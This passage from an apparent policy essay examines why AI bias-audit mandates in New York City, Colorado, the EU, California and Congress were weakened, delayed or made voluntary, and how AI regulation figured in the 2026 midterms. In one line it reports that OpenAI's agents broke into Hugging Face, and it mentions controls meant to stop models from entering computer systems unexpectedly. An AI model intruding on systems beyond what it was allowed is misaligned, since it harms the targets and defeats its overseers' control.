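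Enforcement may be about to improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that the agency also has more money, more staff and a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission who favours aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is planning firmer AI rules for workers and consumers. None of this is evidence of more action on bias audits in particular. Law firms and consultancies also have a commercial reason to tell employers that a crackdown is coming.

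The law may have survived partly because employers can ignore it at no cost, and so have little reason to spend money on getting it repealed.

### Colorado and the EU: weakened before the start date

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess the risk of discrimination every year. Companies could do the assessment themselves, which made the requirement weaker than a third-party audit. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to June. On 14 May 2026, they repealed it and replaced it with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026).

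The replacement law drops the yearly assessments and relies mainly on telling people about the AI and giving them a chance of human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift in focus from the technology to its effects on people. That is a fair description of the law as a whole, since a rejected applicant may benefit more from a human reviewer than from a risk assessment in the company's files. But because human review helps people one at a time, it won't reveal, as an audit might, that a program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

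Businesses want further changes. In comments on the draft rules, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Tech and banking groups made similar requests, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had already offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw correctly objects that this promise is not binding. That should worry supporters of the law too, because how strictly it is enforced will depend on the attorney general's priorities.

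The courts are another obstacle. xAI sued over Colorado's original 2024 law in April 2026, and enforcement was still on hold in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The law never applied to any decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so it produced no evidence on whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination.

Something similar but milder has happened to the EU AI Act. The Act classes AI for hiring, credit and many other uses as high-risk, and requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale. For hiring software, the developer checks its own product against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. Only certain biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European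 Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Lobbying was only part of the reason. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, so developers would have had to certify their systems against standards that didn't exist yet. In both Colorado and the EU, legislators passed a general duty and left the details for later, which gave opponents a second chance to argue about the duty as well as the details.

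### The European platform audits

The audit requirement in the Digital Services Act has held up better. Any online platform or search engine that reaches 45 million people a month in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including assessing the risks from its recommendation algorithms. An auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform has to publish the report and say how it will respond to any criticism.

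Platforms published the first of these reports in late 2024. The obligation is still in place two years later, despite open hostility from the US government.

Two differences from New York's law probably explain much of this. First, the European Commission decides which services are covered and publishes their names, about two dozen so far, so a platform can't exempt itself and anyone can tell whose report is missing. Second, the potential fine is large enough to matter to a company the size of Google. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and failures of transparency.

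That fine shows that the regulator is willing to act, but it is little evidence of what audits achieve, because the Commission opened its investigation before any platform had published an audit. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, both American and European laws often leave it vague what "auditing" an AI system means. A platform audit checks compliance with a long list of legal duties, and it may not show whether an algorithm treats women and men differently.

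### Outside audits of the most advanced models

State bills mostly lost their outside audit requirements for developers of the most capable models before becoming law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a yearly third-party audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One version of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed in September 2025.

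SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model's risks. A company that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that it used none.

In New York State, the sponsors of the RAISE Act also dropped a requirement for a yearly outside audit before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

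Colorado, California and New York all moved from requiring checks towards requiring disclosure. Disclosure costs companies less and doesn't require them to let outsiders examine their systems. It also lets legislators say that they have acted. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what companies claim about themselves, which disclosure rules don't require.

California may be changing direction. It enacted another bill, SB 813, in 2026, according to Mills's report on Colorado. The bill began in 2025 as a plan to let state-designated private bodies certify AI models at the developer's request.

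The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that an executive order in June 2026 let companies offer their models to national security agencies for review before launch, but gave the government no authority to block a release. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates.

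Trump's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and publishing the results isn't among the dated commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

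These audits would also look for different problems from those in most of the polls on bias. The White House describes company controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. So a company could keep every promise in the accord without anyone testing whether its models discriminate.

Still, six of the most important AI companies have publicly agreed to outside audits by a set date. If one of them has no auditor in January, journalists will notice, which gives the companies a stronger incentive to comply than most New York employers have under a binding law.

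*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government.
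- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but has no binding federal safety standards.

None of the bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so if the next Congress passed it on its first day, those measures would start in July 2028.

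A House committee approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, including one that would have required outside audits of advanced developers. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Senate had several competing AI bills at the time and no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Why popular rules lose ground

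Legislators keep removing audit requirements even though about three-quarters of Americans say they support audits. The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a general explanation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a rule's costs fall on a few organisations and its benefits are spread thinly over many people, those organisations have a strong reason to fight it, while the people who benefit have hardly any reason to defend it.

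Suppose an audit law costs each of 1,000 companies $100,000 and gives each of 10 million job applicants a benefit worth $20. The law would produce $200 million in benefits at a cost of $100 million. But a company facing a $100,000 cost has reason to hire a lawyer to write to the attorney general. No applicant will spend an afternoon defending a $20 benefit, and most will never know they received it.

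Wilson thought such rules pass when someone takes up the public's cause, often after a scandal. Politicians such as Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and advocacy groups have done this for AI. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently". Such rules run into difficulty after they become law, when the scandal has faded but the companies remain.

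Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on matters that voters ignore, because officials then rely on the companies' expertise and hear from few other people. Companies lose much of this advantage once an issue becomes prominent. Few voters pay attention to the definition of an "automated employment decision tool", and the city could narrow it without anyone having to vote against auditing AI for bias. A politician who would never oppose audits in public can also accept a later start date or a smaller enforcement budget.

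*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, 2012) compared government policy with majority opinion on 39 policies in the 50 American states. The two matched only about half the time, though more often on issues that attracted more public attention.

Companies can also try to replace many state laws with one weaker federal law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political network with large donations from investors and OpenAI's president, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state rules, and that its groups have spent heavily against state lawmakers who push such rules. There is a reasonable case for a single rulebook, since fifty different audit standards would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. But a national law that overrode state audit requirements without setting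 its own would leave no audit requirements in place.

Efforts to block state AI rules have so far failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a freeze on such rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order singled out Colorado's. The order can't repeal state laws, but the prospect of a lawsuit may make states more willing to revise them.

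Pressure can also come from companies that say they want regulation. Anthropic has backed groups that favour stronger safeguards, but in October 2026 a federal bill it had drafted leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have forestalled stricter laws.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik followed major US reforms for years after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because it transformed the industry and the remaining airlines had built their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left the old interest groups in place, and Congress gradually gave them new loopholes. By this reasoning, an audit law is most likely to last once people depend on it, for instance auditors who earn their living from it, or companies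 that have paid for compliance and don't want careless rivals to escape the cost.

The European platform audits have begun to give large accounting firms a stake in keeping the mandate. Local Law 144 has produced so few audits that hardly anyone would lose if it were repealed, and Colorado repealed its 2024 law before anyone depended on it. But auditors earn more when more audits are required, so they may defend the mandate while resisting stricter standards that would make their clients unhappy.

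### What happens when a popular policy goes to a vote

A policy can lose much of its support between a poll and a ballot, and gun control is a well-known American example. Polls have regularly found that more than 80% of Americans favour background checks on all gun buyers. State ballot measures proposing versions of this won 59% of the vote in Washington State in 2014, about 50% in Nevada in 2016 and 48% in Maine the same year.

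Voters in a referendum have heard from an opposing campaign and seen the details of an actual law, and many vote no if they are unsure. The opposing arguments in the Maryland surveys barely changed support for audits, but they came from researchers who were trying to be fair, not from a party or neighbour repeating them every week.

If the 74% support for audits in the group's 2026 survey fell as much as support did in Washington State, a slim majority would remain. A fall as large as Maine's would leave about 40%. Maine is probably too pessimistic a comparison, because there is no large public movement against audits comparable to the gun rights movement. But people have thought about guns for much longer, so their answers to pollsters about guns should be firmer than their answers about algorithms.

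Most audit rules will never face a referendum, so voters can defend them only by choosing between candidates, who also have views on many other issues. A rule that 74% of voters support can therefore be politically weaker than one that 20% support, if the 20% will change their vote over it.

### Was AI regulation a voting issue in 2026?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and whistleblowers came forward at AI companies. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by September alarm over AI was producing unusual cooperation between the parties in Congress, with the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over AI with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters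 Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for candidates in the next presidential election to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

Much of this case rests on data centres. In November, opponents of their development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. These votes are poor evidence about audits, because someone could vote against a nearby data centre without having any view on whether its owner needs an auditor. A data centre may raise a household's electricity bill or draw on its water supply, and the people nearby know exactly what they would gain by stopping it. In Wilson's terms, the residents are now the ones with a concentrated cost. Bias in hiring software, by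 contrast, is invisible to most of the people it harms.

AI itself seems to have little influence on how people vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described a post-election survey in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. In the same research, AI companies and data centres were among the industries people wanted Democrats to crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The two findings are compatible, since people can want a crackdown and still vote on the cost of living.

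One per cent of voters can decide only very close races. Suppose that those voters split three to one in favour of candidates who want stricter rules. The net gain for those candidates is:

$$1\% \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Pew Research Center found something similar in July 2026, when it asked registered voters an open question about which one issue they most wanted to hear local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic issues were named by 29%, government ethics and reform by 9%, and immigration by 7%. Fewer than 4% named AI. The survey took place in the week of 6 July, before the Hugging Face break-in became news, so it doesn't capture reactions to that. Some of those who named an economic issue may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI.

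The contrast with Harbath's 81% comes largely from the difference in questions. Few people will call a plan for AI and jobs unimportant when a pollster brings it up, whereas an open question shows what is already on their minds. Congressional staff seem to have had a realistic view of voters' priorities. In a survey published in the spring, 6% of senior staffers named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

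Campaign spending offers a more direct test, because two well-funded networks fought over AI regulation itself. Leading the Future wanted light rules, and Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (A super PAC is a group that can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.)

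The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted stricter rules could choose either man, so the result is almost no evidence of how many such voters there were. The fact that both men campaigned on AI safety suggests that neither thought opposing it would win a Democratic primary.

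In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. But most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards, so the losses seem to reflect a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI rules. We can learn little from Leading the Future's wins either, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

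*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the backlash changed how the industry's groups campaigned. But their money can probably still buy influence in some places, such as through comments on draft rules. A comment needs to persuade only a few officials, and hardly anyone else will read it, whereas a television advert has to persuade thousands of people who may dislike AI companies.

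Public opinion may matter even if AI is not yet a voting issue. The best argument for this comes from R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), which argues that legislators worry about inattentive voters who could become angry later if an opponent shows them a harmful result and a vote that led to it. A member of Congress who votes to block audits in 2026 might have to explain that vote after an AI disaster in 2028. This would explain the stronger bills in December and the absence of any override of stronger state laws, even though voters had mostly been thinking about prices.

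Pressure of this kind depends on people thinking another incident is likely. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, Anthony Downs described how public alarm about a problem tends to fade as people learn what the solution costs and another problem takes its place. The first real test of an audit law with an 18-month delay would come well into that decline, while regulators were still writing the definitions and companies were still sending comments.
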